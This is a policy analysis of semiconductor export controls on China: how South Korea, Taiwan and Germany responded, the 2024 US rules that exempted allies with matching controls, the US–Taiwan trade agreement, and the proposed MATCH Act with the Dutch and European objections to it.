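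South Korea does restrict what reaches China when its own industry is at risk. Companies need the ministry's approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies" to any country, and the legislature strengthened the law behind this list in 2023 and 2024. Theft is a problem, and in September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of stealing secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. These rules protect Samsung's lead over its Chinese competitors, but they do not stop Samsung from selling finished chips to China.

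### US permission for the Korean factories in China

The Korean factories in China need American tools and parts, so they depend on US government decisions. The October 2022 licence requirement for supplies to advanced chip plants in China applied to Korean-owned plants too. BIS at first gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year authorisation. In October 2023 it made their factories "validated end-users", a status that let suppliers ship approved equipment to them indefinitely without individual licences.

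On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from 31 December. It intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology, and a memory plant that cannot upgrade loses value as chips improve. TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost the same status on the same day. At the end of December Reuters reported that Washington had approved the Korean companies' tool shipments for 2026 under an annual licence, which replaced their open-ended permission.

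BIS gave these permissions to companies and did not make them conditional on any Korean law, unlike the Russia exemption that South Korea won in March 2022. South Korea's government could therefore have its largest exporters protected in China without restricting anything itself. Allen and Goldston attribute its reluctance to the country's dependence on exports and to fear of Chinese retaliation. But in December 2024 the United States extended its own rules to South Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used with AI chips, because it judged that South Korea lacked equivalent controls.

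### Taiwan's chipmakers under US law

TSMC, which makes more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, has followed US rules on sales to China for years without any equivalent Taiwanese rule. In 2019 it manufactured Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI chip. A year later it stopped supplying Huawei to comply with the US foreign direct product rule. Huawei's revenue fell 23 percent between 2019 and 2021, and the company temporarily gave up whole lines of business.

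The US rule works less well when TSMC does not know the real customer. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a newer Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910B. The Wire China reported that a Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them on to Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which imposes stricter requirements on contract chipmakers. Yee (2026) reports in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* that in August 2026 the chair of the House committee on China was still pressing BIS to make clear that this rule remained in force.

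US rules on goods also don't cover some of the work Taiwanese engineers do. DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, found in 2024 that Taiwanese engineers were working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain. Bitmain obtained export-controlled AI chips with their help and with manufacturing and packaging by Taiwanese companies. Taiwan had no export controls on services, which might have covered the engineers' work.

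### What Taiwan controls itself

Taiwan keeps a separate list of high-tech goods for Russia and Belarus, but it treats China as a "restricted region" only for 12 categories of equipment for making chips from silicon wafers. Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS (2026), reported on 2 November 2026 that the restricted-region controls left out chips and key wafer materials and had no matching criminal penalties. The legislature held a hearing that day on amending the Foreign Trade Act, after several cases of criminal groups shipping advanced chips to China through Taiwan.

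*Export Controls Beyond Security*, a consultancy brief by Mariani, lists Taiwan with Japan and the Netherlands among the governments that made commitments to Washington in January 2023. Other accounts of that deal name only Japan and the Netherlands, and Taiwan's short list of equipment controlled for export to China shows no sign of such a commitment.

Taiwan went further in restricting specific buyers. In June 2025 its trade administration added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own entity list, along with about 600 other organisations from several countries. Taiwanese exporters now need permission to sell either company strategic high-tech goods. As of March 2025, no US ally had publicly done the same. The listing probably changed little for advanced chips, which US rules already kept from both companies. It could matter more for Taiwanese materials and equipment that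 contain no American technology.

Taiwan has long been stricter about investment and expertise than about goods. Since 2002 it has limited the chip plants that Taiwanese companies may build in China. In 2022 it strengthened protection of trade secrets for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, and required people who work on such core technologies to pass a review before travelling to China. As in South Korea, these measures help keep the country's most valuable industry at home. Taiwan's government was therefore willing to restrict business with China well before it listed Huawei, but it left most control of chip sales to the United States.

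### Article 5.2 of the US–Taiwan trade agreement

A trade agreement signed on 12 February 2026 would commit Taiwan to much more. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) lists the parties as the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which stand in for embassies because the two governments have no formal diplomatic relations. The United States agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. In return, according to Yee, Taiwan agreed to reduce its trade barriers, and Taiwanese companies pledged at least $250 billion of investment.

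Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires Taiwan to align its export controls with those of the United States, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule" on semiconductors, and to ensure its companies do not supply what American companies may not. Taiwan must adopt new measures to stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and machine tools from being diverted to "covered nations", a term in US defence law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It must also create criminal penalties for violations, extend its controls to intangible technology, and expand its end-use rules, which so far cover weapons of mass destruction, to other threats to national security.

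The commitment on Chinese companies is weaker. Taiwan must "cooperate and regularly consult" with the United States, aiming to restrict business with organisations on the US Entity List, but it does not have to copy the list.

It is also unclear what alignment with the foreign direct product rule would involve. Taiwan could require its own licence whenever a chip made in Taiwan needs an American one, as it did for Russia. Or it could claim authority over goods made in other countries with Taiwanese technology, which would be a much larger step. Just Security takes the article to mean that Taiwan must write the US rule into its own regulations, but the text requires only that Taiwan "align" its rules.

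The reward for Taiwan's exporters is less certain than the Russia exemption. Under Article 5.4, if Washington finds that Taiwan is cooperating on security, Washington "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, but it does not have to lift any requirement.

None of this was binding in late November 2026. The agreement takes effect only after both sides confirm in writing that they have completed their internal procedures, which in Taiwan include approval by the opposition-controlled legislature. The US Supreme Court ruled soon after the signing that the tariffs central to the deal were unconstitutional, and opposition lawmakers suggested renegotiating it, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In early March the government was still waiting to hear from Washington about the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting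 U.S. notification* (2026).

Vice premier Cheng Li-chiun said on 26 November that the government would submit the agreement once the United States had finished a separate trade investigation, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). That investigation had just produced a proposed tariff of 15 percent, which the United States could not make final before early 2027. Just Security therefore goes too far when it describes Taiwan as already obliged to change its rules. Still, the agreement partly prompted the November hearing on the Foreign Trade Act.

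### Germany, Zeiss and Trumpf

ASML assembles its lithography machines in the Netherlands, but two German companies make parts that it cannot get elsewhere. Carl Zeiss supplies the mirrors for its extreme ultraviolet machines and the lenses for its immersion machines. Trumpf makes the laser that produces the extreme ultraviolet light by striking droplets of molten tin.

These parts normally travel from Germany to the Netherlands, and trade between EU members needs no export licence except for a short list of very sensitive items. The finished machine then ships from the Netherlands to China, so the Dutch government decides whether to allow the sale. A German licence matters mainly for parts that go directly from Germany to China. According to a Bloomberg report that Allen and Goldston cite, senior US officials asked Germany in March 2024 to block shipments of Zeiss components to China, and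 the German government was reluctant.

On 17 July 2024, 649 days after the first US rule, Germany added several types of chipmaking equipment to its national control list, including tools for inspecting wafers and for dry etching, which removes material with gas or plasma instead of liquid. German officials told Allen and Goldston that the purpose was to align with US controls. The controls apply in principle to every country, although officials said that EU members and other allies were effectively exempt.

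The same officials said that Germany could single out one country only through sanctions. Germany restricts exports to Russia this way, by enforcing EU sanctions that ban whole categories of goods and name particular buyers. The EU's members agreed unanimously on those sanctions but have not agreed on anything similar for Chinese chipmakers.

EU law has nevertheless governed more of these controls since 2024. German exporters now need a licence for the chipmaking equipment added to the EU's common list in 2025, whether or not it is on Germany's national list. For items that remain on national lists, Mariani describes a 2025 Commission recommendation under which member states share information before adopting new controls. Germany could still go further by adding items to its own list or refusing more licences, but it would depend on the Dutch to restrict complete lithography machines.

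### Each government's two policies

| | Controls on Russia | Controls on China's chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Items on the regimes' lists and, from March 2022, 57 others, which became 798 in April 2023 | Nothing beyond the regimes' lists as of March 2025, apart from approval for exports of national core technologies to any country |
| Taiwan | A separate list for Russia and Belarus, with 57 products in spring 2022 and 52 more entries in January 2023 | 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, plus Huawei and SMIC as named buyers since June 2025; no general control on chips as of November 2026 |
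| Germany | EU sanctions that ban categories of goods and name buyers | Licences for listed chipmaking equipment under national rules since July 2024 and EU rules since late 2025, for all destinations outside the EU |

A lack of administrative capacity cannot alone explain these differences. South Korea's trade ministry began controlling exports of 57 more products to Russia within 26 days of postponing a decision on them, but more than two years after the October 2022 rule, it had added no controls for China's chip industry. Taiwan's trade officials maintain a far longer list for Russia than for China. Similarly, Allen and Goldston think legal powers cannot by themselves account for the allies' failure to match US controls.

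Administrative capacity could still affect how far a government restricts exports. Refusing almost every sale to a small market is easier than judging thousands of sales to a large one, where most buyers are ordinary companies. Licensing South Korea's chip trade with China would take far more staff than stopping its chip trade with Russia.

General alignment with Washington does not fully explain why their policies on Russia and China differed either, because all three governments sided with the United States on Russia and continued to depend on it for their security. South Korea is the clearest example. Moon Jae-in's government was hesitant but matched the US controls on Russia, while the government of his more pro-American successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, did not follow the October 2022 rule on China.

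Germany is a weaker test because it never controlled the main decisions on lithography. US law already covered many of the most advanced chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, so their governments had less need to act. But the US rules for Russia also covered many of their chips, and Washington still wanted matching controls and offered an exemption in return. It made no such offer for the China controls in October 2022.

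## The 2024 US rules that exempted allies with matching chip controls

The October 2022 controls on China did not exempt allies that adopted matching controls. BIS returned to that kind of exemption in two 2024 rules. The September rule covered quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, and it eased American exports to countries with equivalent controls. The December rule extended US law to foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS asked much less of those 33 countries than it had asked of its partners against Russia.

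### The September rule and its licence exception

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), took effect on 6 September 2024. It covered quantum computers and their components, industrial 3D printing, scanning electron microscopes, dry-etching tools, masks for EUV lithography and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. Exporters now needed a licence to send these items to any country. Miller & Chevalier noted that this included Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which are normally free of such controls. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for China and approval for a group of close partners.

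A new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, removes the licence requirement for exports to countries that have equivalent controls on the same item. It also covers trade in the item among those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which countries qualify for each item and published the results in a table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

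| First eligible | Governments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom | 8 |
| 17 September 2024 | Denmark, Finland | 10 |
| 1 November 2024 | Norway | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovenia | 14 |

Only five of the 14 qualified for every item: Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Japan qualified immediately for dry-etching tools and 11 days later for quantum computers, electron microscopes and gate-all-around technology, but not for EUV masks or 3D printing. South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify for any item.

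In 2024, BIS exempted a country only once its controls were in place. Finland's new export control law took effect on 15 September, and BIS added the country to the exempt list two days later. BIS had been less strict about timing in 2022, when it exempted South Korea from the Russia rules 22 days before South Korea applied the controls it had promised.

However, the 2024 exemption required narrower matching than the Russia exemption did. A government had to control the same items at equivalent technical thresholds, but it did not have to refuse sales to China. The 2024 exemption mainly made it easier for an ally to buy American goods, whereas the Russia exemption freed the ally's own products from US licensing.

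### "Wassenaar minus one"

BIS acknowledged that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted these controls, and said the United States would still try to have them added. Russia, as a member, could block that, but it could not stop other members from controlling items that were not on the common list. Each government therefore added similar technical descriptions to its national list, which required no vote.

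A CSIS timeline shows that several allies imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors before the United States did. France acted in February 2024, followed by the United Kingdom in March, Canada in June, Italy in July, and Spain and Australia in August. The Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls within two days of the American rule.

Officials and analysts called the general idea "Wassenaar minus one", which could mean either expelling Russia or carrying on without it. The United States and the EU discussed the idea at a Trade and Technology Council meeting in January 2024. In May, EU ministers reviewed a European Commission proposal for carrying on without Russia, which would let the EU adopt controls that the other Wassenaar members supported even if Russia vetoed them.

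Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission's vice-president, wanted one set of controls for the whole EU because goods move freely between its members. A product that needs an export licence in one country can go to another that does not control it and leave the EU from there. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies, supported adopting the blocked proposals. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime. The Commission's expansion of the EU list in September 2025 partly achieved what Dombrovskis wanted.

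CSIS reported that experts considered the American licence exception more flexible than expelling Russia or founding a new body, and that it already worked as a multilateral regime in practice. No government had to join anything or name China as the target. But it depends on Washington knowing which countries have companies that make the technology, and a supplier it overlooks can keep selling. CSIS also warned that the United States might return to applying its own law abroad if partners did not adopt equivalent controls.

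Fourteen governments is far more than the two that followed the United States on chipmaking tools in 2023, but the comparison makes the September rule look better than it should. Much of the rule's list covers quantum technology, where there was probably little trade with China to lose, whereas Chinese chipmakers were already buying large quantities of Dutch and Japanese tools.

### Two new rules for foreign-made chipmaking tools

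On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reach of US law further. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explained that Chinese organisations were still buying chipmaking tools made outside the United States with American technology, or with components that depended on it. Two new foreign direct product rules covered such tools, and companies had to comply from 31 December.

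One rule covers certain advanced tools going to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers sales to companies that BIS linked to advanced chip production and marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. It applies to a wider range of equipment, some of it fairly ordinary, and to goods that will go into equipment one of these companies makes or orders. On the same day, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List but did not mark all of them with Footnote 5.

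Both rules keep the usual test of how a tool was made, but they also apply if the tool contains a part, even just a chip, from a plant that depends on specified US technology. BIS had concluded that American tools were so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one of them. It also removed the minimum share of American content for the tools covered by the rules, so a single US-origin chip could bring a tool under US law. According to Allen and Goldston, the rule in effect treats all the world's chips as American in origin. Nearly all modern chipmaking tools need chips to work, so the United States was claiming authority over nearly all the tools on its list, wherever they were made.

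### The 33 exempt countries

BIS then gave up most of that authority where it mattered most by exempting 33 countries: 25 EU members plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All 33 are also on the Russia Exclusions List. The other five places on the Russia list, which are not exempt here, are Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, South Korea and Taiwan. The first three probably matter little to the trade in chipmaking tools. Singapore and Israel are on neither list.

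BIS said the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". This explains why Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not exempt, since they follow the Wassenaar control list but are not members. It does not fully explain why South Korea is not exempt, since it is a member and had given its trade ministry the necessary legal power four months earlier. South Korea had not used that power, but BIS cited only having the authority, not using it.

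When BIS issued the December rule, its table for the September exception recognised equivalent controls in only 14 countries, all among the 33 that the new rule exempted. BIS had therefore exempted the other 19 without recognising any of their controls under the September rule. The two rules cover different items, so some of the 19 may have controlled relevant tools, though most of the 19 probably made few such tools.

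An unlisted country can still become exempt from the rule on advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. BIS counts controls as equivalent only if the country puts the item on its control list and applies the same licensing policy as the United States. Japan and the Netherlands might well fail that test, since neither is known to apply the US presumption of denial. South Korea would therefore have to go further than either of them to get the same exemption.

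BIS softened the rule on listed companies for South Korea. Exporters there need a US licence for only one category of equipment, and they won't need that licence if their government adopts an equivalent control. The December controls on high-bandwidth memory have no exemption for any country.

### How the exemption works for a company

Suppose a Japanese company and a Taiwanese company each make the same advanced tool at home, and each tool contains one chip made with American equipment. The Taiwanese company needs a US licence to sell its tool to any buyer in China. The Japanese company needs a licence only if Japanese law requires one.

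Unlike the Russia rules, the December rules also depend on who owns the exporter. A Chinese-owned company in Germany cannot use the exemption for advanced tools, even though Germany is on the list. A Japanese company exporting an advanced tool to China from a factory in Malaysia needs a US licence, because Malaysia is not exempt. But if that factory sells other equipment to one of the specially marked Chinese companies, it needs a US licence for only one category, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for nearly all of them.

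The exemption also leaves older US rules in place. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software without US licences. The case was based on BIS's 2020 foreign direct product rule for Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier, so Germany's place on the December 2024 list would not have helped Bosch.

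### Comparison with the Russia exemption

| | Russia rules, from 2022 | September 2024 exception | December 2024 exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments exempt | 38 by February 2023 | 14 by 2 December 2024 | 33 |
| What a government had to do | Commit to matching controls | Have equivalent controls in place for each item | Nothing further if BIS listed it; otherwise adopt equivalent controls |
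| Policy on sales to the target country | Close to the US policy of denial | No condition | No condition for listed countries; the US policy for others |
| What no longer needs a US licence | Foreign-made goods for Russia | Listed items sent to exempt countries | Foreign-made chipmaking tools for China |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Both exempt | Neither exempt | Neither exempt |

Governments exempt from the Russia rules had promised to block the same sales, so exempting them allowed little extra trade. Under the December rules, a Dutch or Japanese company can sell China any tool that its own government does not control, and any controlled tool it can get a licence for. It can sell uncontrolled tools even to the Chinese chipmakers that BIS marked on the Entity List, since neither government restricts sales to them by name.

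### Allied consent and the remaining gap

The December exemption arguably preserved the gap the rules were supposed to close. BIS had justified the rules by pointing to China's purchases of foreign tools, but most of the tools China imported in the summer of 2023 had come from Japan and the Netherlands. The new rules could stop a Taiwanese or Singaporean company from replacing an American supplier, but not ASML or a Japanese toolmaker.

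The reply is that the United States needed the cooperation of those same governments. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China could not buy the same equipment from Japan, South Korea or Europe, "so that's why we have to work with them". Dutch and Japanese officials license the tools, know the companies and can inspect their records. Overruling them would have risked losing that help and given their companies another reason to remove American parts from their machines. The exemption also let BIS threaten to take a country off the list.

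Both governments announced further controls on chipmaking tools in January 2025. That fits the view that cooperation was still producing results, although neither government said it had adopted the controls in return for the exemption. The new controls only extended the range of restricted equipment and did not limit sales of uncontrolled tools to particular Chinese chipmakers, so the reply answers only part of the objection. BIS kept its allies' consent by accepting differences in licensing and in the treatment of Chinese buyers that it had not accepted from South Korea over Russia in 2022.

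### The two rules in late 2026

Both exemptions remained in place after the change of US administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended and clarified parts of the December rule but kept its basic structure. The official text of the regulations as of 8 June 2026, in the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, still contained the worldwide licence requirement from September 2024 and the exemption from December. The list of 33 countries was also unchanged in a copy of the regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024).

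The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another major chip rule on 19 November 2026. It restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres and requires licences to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions no change to either 2024 exemption. It also does not mention the components of chipmaking tools, although the administration's AI Action Plan called in July 2025 for closing loopholes in the controls on those components.

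## The MATCH Act of 2026 and the European objection

The exemption that BIS gave 33 countries in December 2024 lets Dutch and Japanese companies sell China some tools that their American competitors may not. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies that make chipmaking tools several months to match US controls on China. The United States would then apply its own law to exports from any country that had not done so. The Dutch government and the European Commission object to the bill, which Congress had not passed as of 8 December 2026.

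### How the bill would work

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), in a draft dated 20 April. In June he drafted another version for the annual defence bill, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

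All four texts work in much the same way. The head of BIS and the secretary of state would first list the tools that China and a few other adversaries, including Russia, cannot make in quantity. They would also list the Chinese plants that most need restricting. At the same time, they would open talks with every "allied supplier country", any friendly country that makes a listed tool or component. Each ally would have to require licences for listed tools going anywhere in China and for all goods within reach of US law going to the listed plants, and would normally have to refuse those licences.

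The bill accepts other policies with "the same practical effect", so an ally would not have to copy American wording. The Netherlands and Japan, whose rules on tools name no country, could keep those rules and refuse applications to export to China. EU governments would find the requirement on listed plants harder to meet, because they can single out named buyers only through sanctions.

At the deadline, the two officials would either certify to Congress that the allies had complied or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to bring exports from the named countries under US law. Its options under the substitute include restricting how foreign toolmakers use American components and "removing existing license exemptions" for allied countries, such as the December 2024 exemption. The bill also adopts the December 2024 rules' broad view of jurisdiction, which covers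 nearly all modern chipmaking tools. BIS would write to the heads of the foreign toolmakers to explain their new obligations and the penalties.

Suppose the Netherlands has missed the deadline in the substitute, and ASML wants to sell an immersion machine to a Chinese company that makes chips for cars. ASML would need a US licence, which BIS would normally refuse even if the Dutch minister had approved the sale. If the buyer were SMIC, US rules would prohibit the sale outright, and ASML's engineers would need a US licence to repair the machines SMIC already has. But the new controls would not apply to a sale to Samsung's plant in Xi'an, because the bill exempts existing plants that stay in foreign hands.

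The Senate bill would have officials judge each country separately and extend US controls only to those that had not complied. Under the House texts, a single holdout would trigger the extension. The new controls on goods would then cover only exports from the noncompliant countries and from the adversaries themselves, but the servicing rule has no such limit. Read literally, it would require a US licence for Japanese engineers to work at a listed Chinese plant if the Netherlands had not complied, even if Japan had. Officials would be allowed, but not required, to lift the controls later for items exported from Japan.

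### Tools and components

The two bills as introduced name DUV immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools, and tools that make vertical connections through a chip so that it can be stacked with others. The House bill covers them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so it would apply to an immersion machine whether or not the machine fell inside the Dutch limit of 2.40 nanometres. The substitute drops this list and relies on entries in the US control list. It requires officials to ignore one of the technical limits in a lithography entry, apparently so that the control still covers the least accurate immersion machines.

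The bill covers components as well as complete machines. The substitute directs officials to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, certain power generators and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place. Germany could therefore be a supplier country, since Zeiss makes optics for ASML, even though the Dutch government licenses the finished machine.

All versions cover a minimum set of tools, most of which stay covered whatever Chinese firms can make. Officials would add other tools only if no adversary made them in high volume and to a comparable standard. This condition is meant to avoid restricting sales that Chinese toolmakers could take over. Under the Senate bill, which has the most exact test, Chinese supply counts as sufficient if it could meet 75 percent of demand from the adversary countries, and as comparable if chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as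 willing to use the Chinese tool.

### Chinese companies and servicing

The House bill's findings list five chip companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and ten suppliers of chipmaking equipment, including NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. The Senate bill names only the five chip companies. Both bills would also restrict plants belonging to the companies' affiliates and research partners, and the House bill would cover any plant that one of the companies has ever owned.

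The substitute covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to a section of an earlier defence act rather than naming them, and it adds every toolmaker based in an adversary country. Huawei and Hua Hong would face the strictest controls only at plants that make advanced chips, which could matter to Hua Hong because it mostly makes older chips.

The bill's controls on servicing could be the hardest for China to work around. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside chip plants to calibrate tools, replace parts and carry out preventive maintenance. Some experts it cites think that without this help the tools in China's most advanced plants would stop working within a year. They may be wrong, because Chinese engineers would have good reason to learn to do the repairs themselves. But unlike a ban on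 new sales, servicing controls would affect machines that China has already bought.

The bill defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. Both bills as introduced would require officials to refuse licences for servicing at the listed plants. The substitute requires a licence but is unclear about how officials should decide. It calls for servicing applications to be "reviewed under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to goods, or simply equal treatment by the United States and its allies. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines in China, which fits the introduced bills better than the substitute.

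### Why reports give two deadlines

Press reports give allies either 150 or 240 days to comply. Both figures are correct, for different versions.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list of tools and plants | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
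| Longest possible waiver | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Latest date with the waiver | 240 days | 240 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Licences for listed tools | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | Denied | Denied | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Companies named | 15 | 5 | None directly | None directly |
| Expires | After 5 years | No expiry date | After 5 years | After 5 years |

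All the periods run from the day the bill becomes law. The figure of 240 days can be confusing because it is both the deadline in the June version and the original deadline plus the full waiver. If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or until 27 October with the waiver.

Officials could grant the waiver only once, and only if they certified that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equally strict controls. The substitute also forbids officials to use the waiver to accept weaker controls.

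Even the longer deadline is short compared with the time allies took to adopt their first chip controls. After the October 2022 rule, Japan took at least 267 days to put its controls into force, and the Netherlands took 329. Only Japan would have met a 300-day limit, and neither country's controls would have passed the bill's test. But both governments had to negotiate an agreement and write new rules then. Now that they have rules on tools, they could change their licensing policies more quickly.

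Giving allies more time also gives Chinese buyers more time to stockpile chipmaking tools. Their imports of these tools rose sharply while the first Dutch controls were pending. The bill would require officials seeking a waiver to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling, but it creates no temporary restrictions for the first 150 or 240 days.

### From committee to the defence bill

By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the bill with support from both parties. It had also approved two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act on sales of advanced AI chips and the Chip Security Act on tracking them. Supporters then tried to attach all three to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and a provision in it can become law without a separate vote.

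Baumgartner's June amendment kept the substitute's deadlines but made some concessions to allies. US officials would consult them when listing tools and plants, and could keep certifications to Congress confidential. A foreign government could then tighten its licensing without Washington announcing it, much as Japan and the Netherlands avoided acknowledging the January 2023 deal.

On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include all three measures. The administration had not taken a public position on them, and they faced significant opposition in the technology industry. The day before, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war.

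On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed including the chip measures in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include three export-control bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

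That account soon looked too confident, at least about the MATCH Act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the bill was too broad and might miss the defence package if lawmakers could not amend it in time. Congress would then return to it in 2027. Gallego still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, so he was disputing the bill's scope rather than its purpose.

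### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that the current arrangement fails to stop China and penalises American companies. Ricketts described US controls as a patchwork of restrictions on particular companies that Beijing evades by using front companies, in a statement from Rep. Baumgartner's office titled *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. He also said that US rules on chipmaking tools are stricter than those of close allies, and that this "puts American companies last".

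China's purchases of Dutch and Japanese tools since October 2022 support much of this argument. The bill would end many of those sales, but it would not give American companies their Chinese customers back. These companies might even lose more Chinese customers, because the United States would have to extend its own controls to every listed tool by the same deadline.

The timing would still be easier on American firms than in October 2022, when they had to stop selling first. The substitute also states that it does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice.

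The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by Manufacturing Dive, argued that controls on chipmaking tools had been critical to the American lead in AI computing power and that the bill would help preserve it. This aim is broader than fair competition, which would require only that American and Dutch companies face the same rules, whether strict or lenient. The sponsors want nearly all sales of the listed tools to stop.

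The bill's sponsors also present it as a form of diplomacy. Kim said in *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, released by Senate Democrats, that it reinforces the use of diplomacy. The Senate bill describes an agreement, helped by "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable route. It requires officials to assess what incentives they might offer and to brief Congress after 90 days, but it doesn't provide any itself.

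### The Dutch and European objection

The Dutch government objects mainly that Washington would decide what a Dutch company may sell. It told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised to do everything in their power to stop it. Sjoerdsma planned to fly to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

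The European Commission has made a similar argument about procedure. In early December, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally, according to IO+. The bill requires consultation, and the June version extends it to the choice of tools and plants, but Congress would already have chosen the outcome. US negotiators could give an ally at most another 60 or 90 days, and could not accept weaker controls in return for something else.

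The sovereignty objection also applies, in part, to a power that BIS already claims, since the agency could withdraw the Netherlands' December 2024 exemption without a new act of Congress. The bill would require BIS to use that power on a fixed date and would leave US officials to judge whether Dutch licensing decisions were strict enough. Under the substitute, those officials would have to reimpose US controls if an ally's licensing practices became materially weaker, even if its law had not changed.

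The economic objection rests on ASML's dependence on Chinese customers. They accounted for about 30 percent of its €32.7 billion in net sales in 2025, or roughly €9.8 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. IO+ put their share at about a fifth in December 2026. The Dutch site's October article put the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. That is probably close to a worst case, because ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned plants in China and Dutch controls already restrict some of the machines in question. The loss would still fall mainly on ASML and its Dutch and German suppliers.

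### Japan's toolmakers

Japanese companies could lose business too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's primary targets, and IO+ adds Tokyo Electron. The Japanese companies make a wider range of equipment than ASML, so more of their products compete directly with American tools.

Japan's current rules would probably fail the bill's test on licensing policy, servicing and named buyers. Japan would have to change all three, or adopt other measures with the same effect, while China remained one of its toolmakers' largest markets.

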